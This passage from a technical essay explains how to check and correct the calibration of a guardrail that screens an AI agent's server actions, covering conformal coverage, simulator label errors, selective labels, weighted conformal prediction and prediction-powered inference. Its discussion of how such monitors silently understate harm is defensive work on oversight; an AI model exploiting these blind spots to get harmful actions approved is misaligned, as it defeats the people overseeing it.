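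Dolgov's results are evidence against measuring the factor once and enlarging every later region by it. Among the better networks, the factor ranged from 3.8 to 6.1 for rotation and from 5.1 to 13.4 for position, depending on the run and the lighting. Computing the factor also requires labelled real cases, which can be used to set the threshold directly.

### Why the two studies differ

One study found coverage of 66–80% and the other 9–38%, although both used the same photographs and the same 90% target. The studies differ in several ways, so no one can attribute the gap to a single cause, but the estimator and the score are the most likely causes.

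Park and colleagues had already tested three networks trained on renderings alone. On Sunlamp, the network that produces a probability map for each keypoint had an average orientation error of 48 degrees, compared with 81 and 93 degrees for the other two, which have different designs. Chenni and colleagues used a map-producing network, while Dolgov used a deliberately simple baseline with an average error above 80 degrees on Sunlamp. The scores also respond differently to hard images, because a keypoint disk widens when the network is less confident, whereas a cone has the same size for every image.

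The loss of coverage therefore depends on the model, the score, the target and the test conditions, as well as the simulator. The server company can't take the loss measured on another system and subtract it from its own target.

Dolgov tried two simple remedies. Adding artificial glare, blur and brightness changes to the training images raised coverage from 21–27% to 33–38% on Lightbox, but only from 9–13% to 13–15% on Sunlamp, where the images have hard shadows and highlights that these changes don't resemble. Adjusting the network's internal normalisation to unlabelled photographs reduced its errors, but the threshold still came from errors on renderings, and coverage reached only 24–40% on Lightbox and 11–20% on Sunlamp.

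### Calibrating on translated images

Chenni and colleagues changed the calibration images instead. They used two image-translation networks, which redraw images from one collection in the style of another without needing matched pairs. CycleGAN works on the whole image, while DUNIT treats the object and the background separately. Both gave the renderings the noise, highlights and glare of the photographs. The satellite's pose stayed the same, so each redrawn image kept its original label. Chenni and colleagues computed new scores and a new threshold from these images and left the pose network unchanged.

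At the 90% target, coverage rose to between 92.4% and 93.6% across both translators and both kinds of lighting. Silent failures fell to at most 3.3% of images at the 90%, 80% and 70% targets, and most of the remaining misses were empty sets.

The sets became much larger. In two example photographs at the 90% target, the median disk radius grew from about 11 pixels to between 86 and 111. The method's single best estimate from each set also got worse, and its median position error on Lightbox rose from under 3 centimetres to about 12. Coverage no longer followed the target closely either. At a 70% target it was between 88% and 92%, so the sets met the target but were larger than necessary. At a 95% target, CycleGAN calibration reached 94.5% on Lightbox and 93.7% on Sunlamp, slightly less than calibration with the unmodified renderings.

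Chenni and colleagues claim no formal guarantee for this repair, because redrawn images are only approximately exchangeable with real ones. The total variation bound limits the remaining loss, but computing it requires labelled real images, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary. The test conditions were also favourable, because the researchers trained the translators on unlabelled photographs from the same Lightbox and Sunlamp sets that they used for testing. A mission could encounter lighting absent from the translators' training data.

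### Wrong inputs and wrong labels

Translation could help here because the renderer's errors are all in the image. The program starts from a pose and draws the satellite in that pose, so the pose label is exact even if the program imitates light on metal foil badly.

A simulator of harm, by contrast, starts from a situation and an action and computes what happens, so the label is its output and may be wrong. If the server company's simulator lacks the rule that a certain database stops when its log directory disappears, it will label deleting the directory harmless. Redrawing the simulated server logs in the style of real ones would make the inputs more realistic but would not correct the label.

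Even for images, the repair depends on the translator not changing the labelled property. *Contrastive Learning for Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation* (2020) describes a test of turning horses into zebras, with training photographs in which zebras fill about twice as much of the frame as horses. *CycleGAN* kept the animals about the same size, but the paper's own method enlarged them to match the zebra photographs. If a translator enlarged a satellite in this way, the satellite's distance label would be wrong. In medicine the problem can affect the diagnosis. Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, warn that a translator can add or remove signs of disease if its target collection contains too many or too few sick patients.

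Learned simulators produce wrong outcomes, often in the dangerous direction of understating how much a change in the scene affects a robot's success. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven world models with a conventional simulator on robot tasks, using pairs of similar scenes between which a policy's success rate changed by at least 30 percentage points. The world model understated the change in 400 of 420 comparisons. In one case, turning a bottle by 20 degrees cut the policy's success from 100% to 0%, but four models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 points. Choosing pairs with large changes makes understatement more likely than overstatement. However, rerunning the conventional simulator reproduced the changes to within about 2 points on average, so the errors are far larger than random variation.

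The baseline world models in *DreamTrue* (2026) often showed a robot completing a task after its grasp had in fact failed. Further training cut the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 points.

Results were better in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), where a world model's predicted success rates for six robot policies had a correlation of 0.983 with the real rates over 90 sessions per policy. This is good evidence for using the model to rank policies, but weaker evidence for using its single predicted outcomes as labels, because errors in individual sessions can cancel out in a success rate. Correlation also ignores scale, so it would be 1 even if every predicted rate were half the real one.

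*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test to the server example. It gave seven language models the recorded state of a software environment, a command and the code that the command runs, and asked for the reply and the resulting state. The models got the state right at least 99% of the time when the command changed nothing, but only 10–23% of the time when it changed something. With five or more changes, many models reported no change, an error that would cause a harmful action to be labelled harmless.

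In cases with three or more changes, four of the models gave exactly the right reply with 50–64% of their wrong states. The test was strict, because one wrong field made the whole state wrong and some fields, such as timestamps, were impossible to predict. The models also ran without their reasoning modes, so a current system would probably do better. Still, a developer who read only the replies would miss many of the false labels.

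### Running the check

A developer with some real outcomes can run the same check on any simulator-calibrated model.

1. **Hold back a real test set.** Nobody should use these cases to train the model, set the threshold or choose between versions. Dolgov followed this rule by selecting networks on renderings alone. Real cases beyond those needed for the test can go into calibration, by themselves or combined with simulated ones. The developer should also record every case removed and why. Park and colleagues planned 3,000 Sunlamp images and kept 2,791. If the missing 209 had all been misses, coverage at the 90% target would have been 61.4% instead of 66.0%.

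2. **Report coverage with an interval.** The Clopper–Pearson interval, which Dolgov uses, follows from the binomial distribution and is valid for small samples. If 45 of 50 sets contain the true outcome, the 95% interval for coverage runs from 78% to 97%. With 180 of 200, it runs from 85% to 94%. The calculation assumes independent cases, so 50 outcomes from one server incident tell the company much less than 50 from separate incidents. The report should cover several targets and give the typical size of the sets. A parallel test on fresh simulated cases helps to locate the fault, since low coverage there means that the procedure is broken.

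3. **Count silent failures separately.** The count should appear both as a share of all cases and as a share of the sets that look valid. If the method can't return an empty set or another warning, every miss belongs in this count.

4. **Break the results down by subgroup.** For one version of Dolgov's network, the position spheres covered 58% of the nearest fifth of Sunlamp targets and 0.1% of the farthest. Even on renderings, where overall coverage was about 90%, it was 93% for the nearest fifth and 81% for the farthest. The server company should separate database restarts from package upgrades, and harmful outcomes from harmless ones. It should choose the groups before seeing the results and give each its own interval, which will be wide for rare harms.

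The company can do all of this for actions that its guardrail allowed, but it cannot measure coverage for refused actions until it collects real outcomes for them.

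## Collecting real outcomes and reweighting them for new decisions

Real outcomes can come from the log of actions that ran, from running a few randomly chosen actions that would otherwise be refused, from trials in a contained setting, and from waiting for slow consequences to appear. The server company will probably need all four, because each supports claims about different actions.

### What the log supports

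The log costs nothing, and it is a fair sample of the actions that the current guardrail allows. If the world model, the threshold and the agent stay the same, the company can calibrate on last month's allowed actions and expect the result to hold for next month's. The log is misleading for judging a new model or a new threshold, because the old model's risk estimates determined which outcomes the log contains.

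Suppose a new world model gives a group of database upgrades a 5% risk of harm, which is right on average. The risk is 1% for the half of the databases that have a recent backup and 9% for the rest. The old model took backups into account and allowed only upgrades of databases with backups, so the log shows harm in 1% of cases. The new model ignores backups, so it appears to overstate the risk fivefold. If the company lowers the new model's estimate to 1% to match the log, the guardrail will start to allow upgrades with a 9% risk.

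Lenders can underestimate defaults when they test a scoring model only on applicants they previously accepted. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) simulates a lender that learns about repayment only from the applicants it accepts. Tests on past accepted applicants suggested that about 1.4% of those the lender's model approved would default, but the rate was about 21% among those it approved from a representative sample of new applicants.

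Retraining on the log can make the model worse. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove this with a lender whose applicants would all repay. Nine in ten are of kind A and the rest are of kind B. The model has a single parameter, so raising its estimate for B lowers its estimate for A. With every outcome available, the best it can do is give both kinds a 50% chance of repaying. But the lender accepts only kind B, and retraining on those loans pushes the parameter to its limit, where the model gives B its highest possible chance of repaying and A its lowest. More retraining won't help, because A never gets a loan. World models used in practice have far more parameters, but they also use what they learned from allowed actions to predict the outcomes of refused ones.

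### Letting some refused actions run

The payments company Stripe has a similar problem, because it never learns whether a payment it blocked was fraudulent. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* (Manapat, 2018) describes its solution. In the simplest version, Stripe lets through a random 5% of the payments it would have blocked and counts each one as 20. In Manapat's illustration, the model would block 100,000 of a million payments. Stripe lets 5,000 of these through and 4,000 are fraudulent, which implies about 80,000 frauds among the 100,000. Another 10,000 frauds occur among the payments the model would allow. The model therefore catches about 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%.

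The server company can do the same for refused actions whose worst plausible outcome it can tolerate, such as upgrades on machines with a fresh snapshot. If it runs a random 100 of 2,000 refused upgrades and four cause an outage, the estimated risk is 4%, with a 95% interval from 1.1% to 9.9%. The interval is wide, but this is the company's first real evidence about these upgrades. The estimate does not apply to actions the company considered too dangerous to include.

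Manapat recommends letting actions run with a probability that falls as the risk score rises. A risk team might deliberately accept, say, $10,000 a month in fraud losses, and Manapat would spend most of it near the threshold, where the model is least certain. This suits a server company that is considering moving its threshold from 1% to 2%. It is less suitable for checking whether actions with a stated 40% risk really are that dangerous, since few of them would run. *Hidden Tails* (2026) considers how to spend such a budget when the concern is the average loss in the worst cases. It ranks cases by how much observing the outcome would reduce uncertainty about that loss, per unit of cost.

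When Stripe decides on a payment, it records the payment's probability of going through and what the model would have done. It can then test any number of new models and thresholds on the same data. Manapat also warns that the random choices must apply to independent events. A fraudster may try a card ten times in a row, so Stripe should allow or block the whole session. For an agent, the equivalent is probably a whole task, because steps within a task affect one another.

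### Contained trials and slow outcomes

The company can run actions that are too dangerous for live servers on the cloned machine described earlier. The outcomes are real for the clone and can show which services stop when a directory is deleted, but not whether customers lose orders, because the clone has no customers. The company can check how well the clone matches a live server by running allowed actions on both, though agreement on restarts is weak evidence that they would agree on deletions. It should choose the refused actions for these trials at random, because engineers tend to pick the ones they already understand.

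Some harms take time to appear. Cardholders may need two months to notice and dispute a fraudulent payment, which is why Manapat describes leaving a 60-day gap between the newest labelled payments and the day of training. Harm on a server can also be delayed, since a broken backup does no visible damage until someone needs to restore it. Suppose 10,000 actions each carry a 1% risk, and 40% of the harms take more than a month to appear. If the company labels every action after a month, it will record about 60 harms instead of 100, and all 40 wrong labels will mark harmful actions as safe.

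The company has to wait before adding any recent action, including those that have already caused harm. If it adds the harmful ones early and holds back the rest, it will overestimate the risk. Some cases will also drop out before their outcome is known, for example because someone retires the server. Kozodoi and colleagues describe the same problem with loans that customers repay early. The company needs to label such cases "unknown" rather than "harmless".

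### Weighted conformal prediction

Exploration produces a log in which some kinds of action are much rarer than among the agent's proposals. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, adapted conformal prediction to such data. They assume that calibration cases and new cases differ only in how often each x occurs, and that the same x leads to the same distribution of outcomes in both. Each case then gets the weight

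w(x) = (probability of x among new cases) / (probability of x among calibration cases).

The score threshold for a new case x is the smallest t at which the calibration cases with scores of t or less hold enough of the total weight:

Σ w(xᵢ) over cases with sᵢ ≤ t  ≥  (1 − α) · [Σ w(xᵢ) over all cases + w(x)].

If no finite t satisfies this, the threshold is infinite. With all weights equal to 1, the rule reduces to the ordinary one. Multiplying all the weights by the same constant does not change the threshold.

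Tibshirani and colleagues tried the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from airfoils. When they resampled the test cases to favour certain conditions, the average coverage of ordinary 90% intervals fell to 82.2%. Weighting with the true ratio raised it to 90.8%.

### Propensity scores and actions that did not run

Lei and Candès (2020), in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects*, used these weights to predict counterfactual outcomes. They write mainly about medical treatments, but the server problem has the same form. Let T = 1 if a proposed action ran and T = 0 if it didn't, and let Y(1) be the outcome that running it produces or would have produced. The propensity score is the probability that a case like x ran:

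e(x) = P(T = 1 | X = x).

By Bayes' rule, the cases in the log have the distribution P(x | T = 1) = e(x)·P(x)/P(T = 1). To make the log represent all proposed actions, the company weights each case by P(x)/P(x | T = 1) = P(T = 1)/e(x). P(T = 1) is the same for every case, so the weight simplifies to 1/e(x). An action that had a 5% chance of running gets a weight of 20, as at Stripe. If the company wants coverage only for the actions that did not run, the weight is (1 − e(x))/e(x).

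Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 restarts and 1,000 upgrades. The guardrail lets a random 90% of the restarts and a random 10% of the upgrades run, so the log contains 900 restarts and 100 upgrades. The model's errors in predicting outage length are spread evenly between 0 and 10 minutes for restarts and between 0 and 40 minutes for upgrades. The company wants 90% coverage over everything the agent proposes.

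Without weights, restarts make up most of the calibration set and the threshold is 9.7 minutes. That covers 97% of restarts but only 24% of upgrades, or about 61% of all proposals. With weights, each restart counts as 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 and each upgrade as 1/0.1 = 10, so each type has a total weight of 1,000, equal to its number of proposals. The threshold rises to about 32 minutes, which covers all restarts and 80% of upgrades, or 90% overall. For the 100 restarts and 900 upgrades that did not run, the weights are 0.11 and 9, and the threshold is about 36 minutes.

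The 90% is still an average, and the upgrades are below it. With only two types of action, the company would do better to calibrate each type separately, which needs no weights. Weighting is more useful when x contains dozens of features and no group of similar cases is large enough to calibrate separately.

The price is a smaller effective sample. A common rule of thumb puts the effective sample size at

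n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

Here it is 2,000²/11,111, so the 1,000 logged outcomes are worth about 360 equally weighted ones.

### Overlap and unmeasured confounding

The method depends on overlap and no unmeasured confounding. Overlap means that every action of interest had some chance of running, so e(x) is above zero. No unmeasured confounding means that, among cases with the same recorded x, whether an action ran is unrelated to the outcome it would produce.

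An ordinary guardrail meets the condition that nothing hidden affects the choice, because it is a program and the company can record everything it used to decide. But a fixed threshold gives every action a propensity of either one or zero, so the refused actions fail the overlap condition. Engineers sometimes override a refusal, which provides outcomes for some of these actions, but they may do so because they know something the log doesn't record. Random exploration satisfies both conditions for the actions it includes.

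Reweighting can fail badly when the choice of which upgrades run depends on information that isn't in the log. Suppose an engineer, instead of a random number, chose the 10% of upgrades that ran, and picked only straightforward ones with prediction errors below 20 minutes. The propensity is still 10% and the weights don't change, but the threshold falls from 32 minutes to 16, and coverage over all proposals falls from 90% to 70%. The problem can't be detected from the log. Medical researchers have long called this problem verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) is about predicting acute coronary syndrome from heart tracings, where the decision to test a patient depends partly on clinical information that the model doesn't receive.

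A company that can't rule out hidden knowledge can still estimate how much of it would be needed to change a conclusion. Jin, Ren and Candès (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis of individual treatment effects*, extend the conformal method to confounded data by assuming a limit on the strength of the confounding. They report the smallest strength that would explain away the evidence for an effect.

When researchers assign actions at random with known probabilities, Lei and Candès prove that their prediction intervals contain the true outcome with probability at least 1 − α, for any sample size and however poor the predictive model is. If these probabilities, called propensities, have to be estimated, the guarantee is only approximate, and it holds for large samples if either the estimated propensities or the model's predicted outcome ranges are accurate. Calibration can safely rely only on the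 propensities, because the accuracy of the model's predictions is what is being tested. This is a strong reason to record the probabilities when the guardrail makes its random choices, instead of reconstructing them later.

### A fixed world model under a changed policy

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, tested weighting on a world model for a robot arm. The model takes two camera frames and a planned movement, and predicts a numerical description of the next frame. The nonconformity score is the distance between the predicted description and that of the frame the camera recorded. Their data are 192 such transitions from 15 episodes in which a physical arm picked up, pushed or folded objects.

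The model's errors tend to be greater for larger movements. Mittal and Gupta ranked the transitions by size of movement, then drew calibration cases that favoured small movements and test cases that favoured large ones, as if a bolder policy had replaced a cautious one. They drew 500 calibration cases and 10,000 test cases, repeated this 50 times at each strength of shift, and never changed the world model. The results for a 90% target were:

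| Strength of shift | No weights | Known weights | Learned weights | Learned weights capped at 5 | Effective sample size (learned weights) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.2% | 90.2% | 90.3% | 90.3% | 500 |
| 0.5 | 81.6% | 90.5% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| 1 | 69.0% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 90.8% | 175 |
| 1.5 | 55.0% | 91.0% | 90.9% | 83.8% | 73 |

At the strongest shift, ordinary 90% sets covered only 55.0% of the test cases, even though all the labels were real. Known weights restored coverage to 91.0%. Learned weights did almost as well without using any outcomes from the new policy. Mittal and Gupta got these weights by training a classifier to tell the two policies' cases apart. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of cases from each policy and gives a case probability h of coming from the new one, that case's weight is h/(1 − h).

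The effective sample size fell from 500 to about 73 because a few large movements carried most of the weight. With 73 independent cases, the standard deviation of coverage across calibration sets would be about 3.5 percentage points, compared with 1.3 points for 500. Manapat saw the same instability at Stripe. A payment with a one in 10,000 chance of going through has a weight of 10,000, and the fraud statistics jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the 90-day window.

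When Mittal and Gupta capped the weights at 5, the effective sample size rose from 73 to 125, but coverage fell to 83.8%. The capped weights describe a milder policy than the new one, with fewer large movements, and the coverage guarantee applies to that milder policy. Mittal and Gupta prove that, as with simulated labels, coverage can fall below the target by at most a total variation distance, in this case between the new policy's distribution and the distribution that the weights imply. The cap raised this distance from 0.9% to 18.7%. An engineer who caps the weights to get steadier results should therefore report the cap and the distribution that the guarantee now covers.

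The experiment shows how badly a change of policy alone can damage calibration, but its conditions favoured reweighting. The calibration and test cases came from the same 192 transitions, so the test contained no new outcomes. Resampling also guaranteed that a given case always had the same outcome and that every test case could appear in the calibration set. The classifier used the one feature that defined the shift, and its formula had exactly the right form. A new policy on a real robot would make movements that aren't in the pool, and its developers wouldn't know which features to compare. The 192 transitions also come from only 15 episodes, so they aren't independent.

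The guarantee covers single steps, but over longer runs a new policy also changes which states the system reaches. Mittal and Gupta show that the correct weight is then how much more often the new policy reaches the state, multiplied by how much more often it chooses the action there. For example, an agent that upgrades packages more readily will soon be working on servers with newer software, and 1/e(x) alone doesn't correct for this shift.

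### Simulated labels and actions that never ran

Reweighting can correct the mix of cases in a simulated data set, but not the outcomes the simulator gets wrong. If half of the simulated actions are restarts but 90% of the real ones are, giving restarts more weight can fix the proportions. If deleting a certain log directory is harmful but the simulator always labels it harmless, giving that case a weight of 10 makes the false label count ten times.

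In terms of probabilities, a simulated case with outcome y would need the weight

[P_real(x) / P_sim(x)] · [P_real(y | x) / P_sim(y | x)].

Weighted conformal prediction uses only the first factor. It assumes that the second equals 1, meaning that the simulator and reality produce the same outcomes for the same x. A faulty simulator violates this assumption. In the earlier example, where the real harm rate is 5% and the simulated rate is 3%, each harmful label would need an extra factor of 5/3 and each harmless one about 0.98. The company can't calculate these factors because it doesn't know the real rate. If the simulator never produces the harm, no finite weight can correct for its absence.

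Reweighting would fail for the spacecraft renderings that Chenni and colleagues used. Their labels are correct, but a renderer has almost no chance of producing an image that looks like a real photograph, so there is no overlap to reweight. Labels from a predictive model have the same weakness as a simulator's. In *Synthetic Counterfactual Labels for Efficient Conformal Counterfactual Inference*, Farzaneh, Zecchin and Simeone (2025) warn that simply adding such labels to Lei and Candès's calibration data generally destroys the coverage guarantee, and they use real labels to correct for this.

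For actions that never ran, e(x) is zero and the weight 1/e(x) is infinite, so the prediction set contains every possible outcome. Lei and Candès point out that the guarantee still holds, but only because such a set always includes the true outcome.

In practice, the warning may never appear, because software that estimates propensities rarely returns exactly zero. Suppose it estimates a propensity of 2% for deleting a production database, although the log contains no such deletion. The new case then has a weight of 50, out of a total of about 2,050 in the restart and upgrade example. The method returns a threshold of about 34 minutes, calculated entirely from restarts and upgrades. The company should therefore search the log for each kind of action before it trusts an interval, and exclude the kinds that never ran.

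Kozodoi and colleagues had a rare set of loans that a lender had approved at random, so they could compare estimates of a scoring model's performance with its actual performance. Across four measures, reweighting the accepted applicants did no better overall than ignoring the rejected ones, probably because the lender had always refused some kinds of applicant, leaving none in the accepted group to reweight. Assigning assumed default probabilities to the rejected applicants worked much better, but the researchers needed the random loans to find that out.

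Some engineers instead rely on outcomes from similar cases. In *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026) plan movements that take a simulated car and quadcopter outside their training data. They give each calibration case a weight that shrinks with its distance from the planned state and control input, assuming that the model's error changes smoothly. Their guarantee falls short of the target by an amount that depends on how much the score distributions differ, and nobody can measure that difference where there are no outcomes. Smoothness is a reasonable assumption for a quadcopter flying slightly faster than before, but a poor one for file systems, where deleting one directory may be harmless and deleting the one next to it may stop a database. For such actions, any bound on the harm must rest on assumptions about the outcome itself.

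## Correcting a simulated harm rate with paired real outcomes

If the company can run some of the refused actions, it can combine a few real outcomes with many simulated ones. Suppose the guardrail has refused 10,400 upgrades on machines with a fresh snapshot, and the company wants to know what share would have caused harm. It simulates all 10,400 and runs 400 of them, chosen at random. Those 400 are paired data because they have both a real and a simulated outcome, while the other 10,000 have only a simulated one.

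Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe how to combine the two groups. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) averages the simulated outcomes over the large group, then adds the average real-minus-simulated difference over the pairs. Write y for the real outcome and f for the simulated one, each equal to 1 for harm and 0 otherwise. With N unpaired cases and n pairs,

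estimate = (1/N) Σ f (unpaired cases) + (1/n) Σ (y − f) (pairs).

The second term, called the rectifier, estimates the simulator's average error. This error is r − s in the earlier formula, and it cannot be estimated from simulated labels alone.

If the pairs are a random sample of the same cases, the estimate is unbiased no matter how bad the simulator is. The first term has expected value E[f] and the rectifier has expected value E[y] − E[f]. Their expected values add up to E[y], the true harm rate.

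This holds even if the simulator shares all of the world model's errors, or if the world model itself supplies the predictions. In the latter case, the company can use the stated probability as f. The rectifier then measures how far real harm exceeds the stated risk on average, which is the model's average miscalibration on these upgrades. The real outcomes in the pairs break the circularity.

### The estimate for 400 pairs

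Suppose the simulator labels 200 of the 10,000 unpaired upgrades harmful, a rate of 2%. The 400 pairs come out as follows:

| | Simulated harm | No simulated harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real harm | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| No real harm | 2 | 378 | 380 |
| Total | 8 | 392 | 400 |

The rectifier is (20 − 8)/400, or 3%, so the PPI estimate is 2% + 3% = 5%. Its variance is

Var(f)/N + Var(y − f)/n.

The first term is 0.02 × 0.98/10,000, or about 0.000002. The second term uses the difference y − f, which equals 1 for 14 pairs, −1 for two pairs and 0 for the rest. The variance of this difference is 16/400 − 0.03² = 0.0391, and dividing by 400 gives about 0.000098. The standard error is the square root of the sum of the two terms, almost exactly one percentage point. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives the half-width of a 95% interval.

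| Method | Estimated harm rate |
|---|---|
| Simulation alone | 2.0% ± 0.3% |
| Real outcomes alone | 5.0% ± 2.1% |
| PPI | 5.0% ± 2.0% |

Simulation alone gives by far the narrowest interval, but it is centered on the wrong value. PPI removes the bias, but its variance is only 16% lower than with real outcomes alone, so the 10,000 simulations add about as much precision as 76 extra real trials.

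The real-only and PPI estimates agree here because the simulated harm rate is 2% in both groups. If 12 of the 400 pairs had shown simulated harm instead of eight, that would have suggested that the draw included too many risky upgrades by chance. PPI uses the simulated outcomes to correct for this kind of chance, so with the same 20 real harms it would have lowered the estimate from 5% to 4%.

These intervals rely on a normal approximation, which is rough with only 20 harms. The exact Clopper–Pearson interval for the real outcomes alone runs from about 3.1% to 7.6%. Its upper end, which a safety claim depends on, is half a percentage point higher than the approximate one.

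Running ten million simulated upgrades instead of 10,000 would reduce the half-width only from 1.96 to 1.94 points, because nearly all the variance comes from the 400 pairs. A better simulator that caught 16 of the 20 real harms and raised four false alarms would reduce it to about 1.5 points.

### Weighting the simulator by its usefulness

A poor simulator can make plain PPI worse than ignoring the simulator. If none of the eight simulated harms had coincided with a real one, the interval would have been ±2.6%, wider than the ±2.1% from real outcomes alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore add a weight λ:

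estimate = average y (pairs) + λ · [average f (unpaired cases) − average f (pairs)].

With λ = 0, the simulated outcomes drop out. With λ = 1, the formula is plain PPI. The variance is lowest at

λ = Cov(y, f) / [(1 + n/N) · Var(f)].

In the example this is 0.014/(1.04 × 0.0196), or about 0.69, and the interval narrows to ±1.9%.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) turns this into a planning rule. When simulated cases are plentiful, the number of real labels needed for a given precision falls by a fraction of about ρ², the squared correlation between real and simulated outcomes. Here ρ is 0.46, so ρ² is 0.21 and the company needs about a fifth fewer labels. To halve the width of its real-only interval, it would need 1,600 real outcomes without the simulator or about 1,300 with it. The company can work this out before running the full set of trials if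 it can guess the harm rate, the share of harms the simulator catches and the simulator's false-alarm rate.

The claim in *PPI++* that its intervals "always improve" on those from the labelled data alone holds only when labels are plentiful, as *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows. The method estimates the weight from the pairs, and the error in that estimate adds variance. For normally distributed data, the tuned method helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.05 for 400 pairs but 0.24 for 20.

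When harms are rare, the weight is less certain than the number of pairs suggests, because it depends on the few harms that appear in both reality and simulation. Six such harms gave a weight of 0.69 here, while four would have given 0.44 and eight 0.93.

A more serious problem is that the usual interval is always narrower than the real-only interval, even if the simulated labels are random noise. The formula narrows the interval based on the observed correlation between simulated and real labels, without accounting for the possibility that this correlation arose by chance. Mani and colleagues tested this on protein data with 20 real labels and a true correlation of 0.81. The intervals covered the right value only 87% of the time, less often than the real-only intervals did.

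Their remedy is cross-fitting. The analyst splits the pairs in half, estimates λ on one half and applies it to the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. This keeps the estimate unbiased but raises the correlation needed with 20 pairs from 0.24 to 0.35.

The simulator must also be independent of the pairs, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses. If engineers fix the simulator's mistakes on the 400 upgrades and then compute the rectifier from the same upgrades, the rectifier will be too small. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports simulations in which 95% intervals from a version without cross-fitting reached only about 87% coverage when a tenth of the cases had labels. The company should freeze the simulator before the trials begin or improve it using separate pairs.

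### Control variates and estimated error rates

PPI++ belongs to an older family of methods that use control variates. A control variate is a quantity that is correlated with the one of interest and has a known average, so its deviation from that average in a sample indicates how chance has skewed the sample. Simulated harm can serve as one because 10,000 cases give a close estimate of its average. Mani and colleagues note that work on control variates from 1981 had already described the loss of precision from estimating the weight, and that survey statisticians have long used estimators equivalent to PPI and PPI++.

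An engineer could instead estimate the simulator's error rates and work backwards to the true harm rate, θ. In the pairs, the simulator catches 6 of 20 harms (30%) and raises false alarms on 2 of 380 harmless upgrades (0.5%). The simulated rate should therefore be 0.30θ + 0.005(1 − θ). Setting this equal to 2% gives θ = 5% again.

However, the interval is ±4.2%, twice as wide as without a simulator. Solving for θ means dividing by the difference between the two rates, about 0.29, which magnifies any error in them. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this method, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, has a larger variance than PPI in large samples. They also show that PPI++ with the best weight reaches the lowest possible variance for yes-or-no outcomes.

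If the company knew the two error rates exactly, the interval would shrink to ±0.9%. It has plenty of data on allowed actions, but using the error rates from those would assume that the simulator detects harm equally well in refused and allowed upgrades. That assumption is part of what the trials are supposed to test.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) still uses estimated error rates. Its method tests whether a language model's failure rate is below a chosen limit, using many labels from an imperfect judge and a few from people. It adjusts the limit for the judge's errors and for the uncertainty in estimating them, and it caps the probability of certifying an unsafe model. The method trades some of PPI's statistical power for information about how the judge fails. The server company can see how its simulator fails from the table of pairs, where 14 of the simulator's 16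 errors are missed harms.

### SureSim: pairing robot trials with simulations

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applied PPI to robot arms that pick up and put down objects. Its framework, SureSim, builds a simulated copy of each real scene. Software generates a 3D model of the object from a single photograph, and the researchers scale the model and place it where the real object stood. The same policy then runs in the real and simulated scenes. Each trial gets a score between 0 and 1, with partial credit for steps such as a successful grasp.

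They tested two policies. The first, a diffusion policy, had learned to put a tomato on a plate from 200 demonstrations, and they tested whether it could handle other objects. The second, π0, is a general-purpose robot model they had fine-tuned on seven objects. Each analysis used 60 pairs, sampled repeatedly from trials with about 120 real objects. They compared the resulting 90% intervals with those from real trials alone.

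| Policy | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of real minus simulated | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 0.72 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, three starting positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

The last row excludes the hardest starting position. π0 averaged 0.98 from the remaining positions, so there was little variation to predict, and subtracting the simulated score only added noise. A company whose actions rarely cause harm could have the same problem.

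The savings in the other rows are smaller than the variances suggest. For the diffusion policy, the variance of the difference is 48% lower than that of the real scores, which would save about 48% of the trials under the normal approximation. SureSim's intervals are valid for any number of trials without that approximation. This guarantee is useful with 60 pairs, but it probably accounts for much of the gap between the expected and actual savings.

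With 700 extra simulations, the diffusion policy's interval narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16. For π0, Badithela and colleagues reused their simulations to imitate a set of up to 50,000, and the interval stopped narrowing within the first 5,000. As in the server example, the remaining uncertainty comes from the rectifier, and only more pairs or a closer match between simulation and reality can reduce it.

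They improved the match without extra real trials by using the same random seed in both scenes and averaging each simulated score over 20 slightly shifted starting positions, so that one lucky or unlucky run wouldn't determine the score. The server company could likewise simulate each upgrade 20 times and use the fraction of runs that end in harm as f.

### Where SureSim departs from its theorem

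SureSim's guarantee assumes that all scenes come from one distribution and that a random draw decides which get a real trial. In the experiments, the paired scenes used the 120 real objects, but the extra simulated scenes used objects from RoboCASA, a separate collection of 3D models. Badithela and colleagues explain that no large collection of real objects with matching models exists. They removed RoboCASA objects with no counterpart in the real set, but the sampling assumption still holds only approximately.

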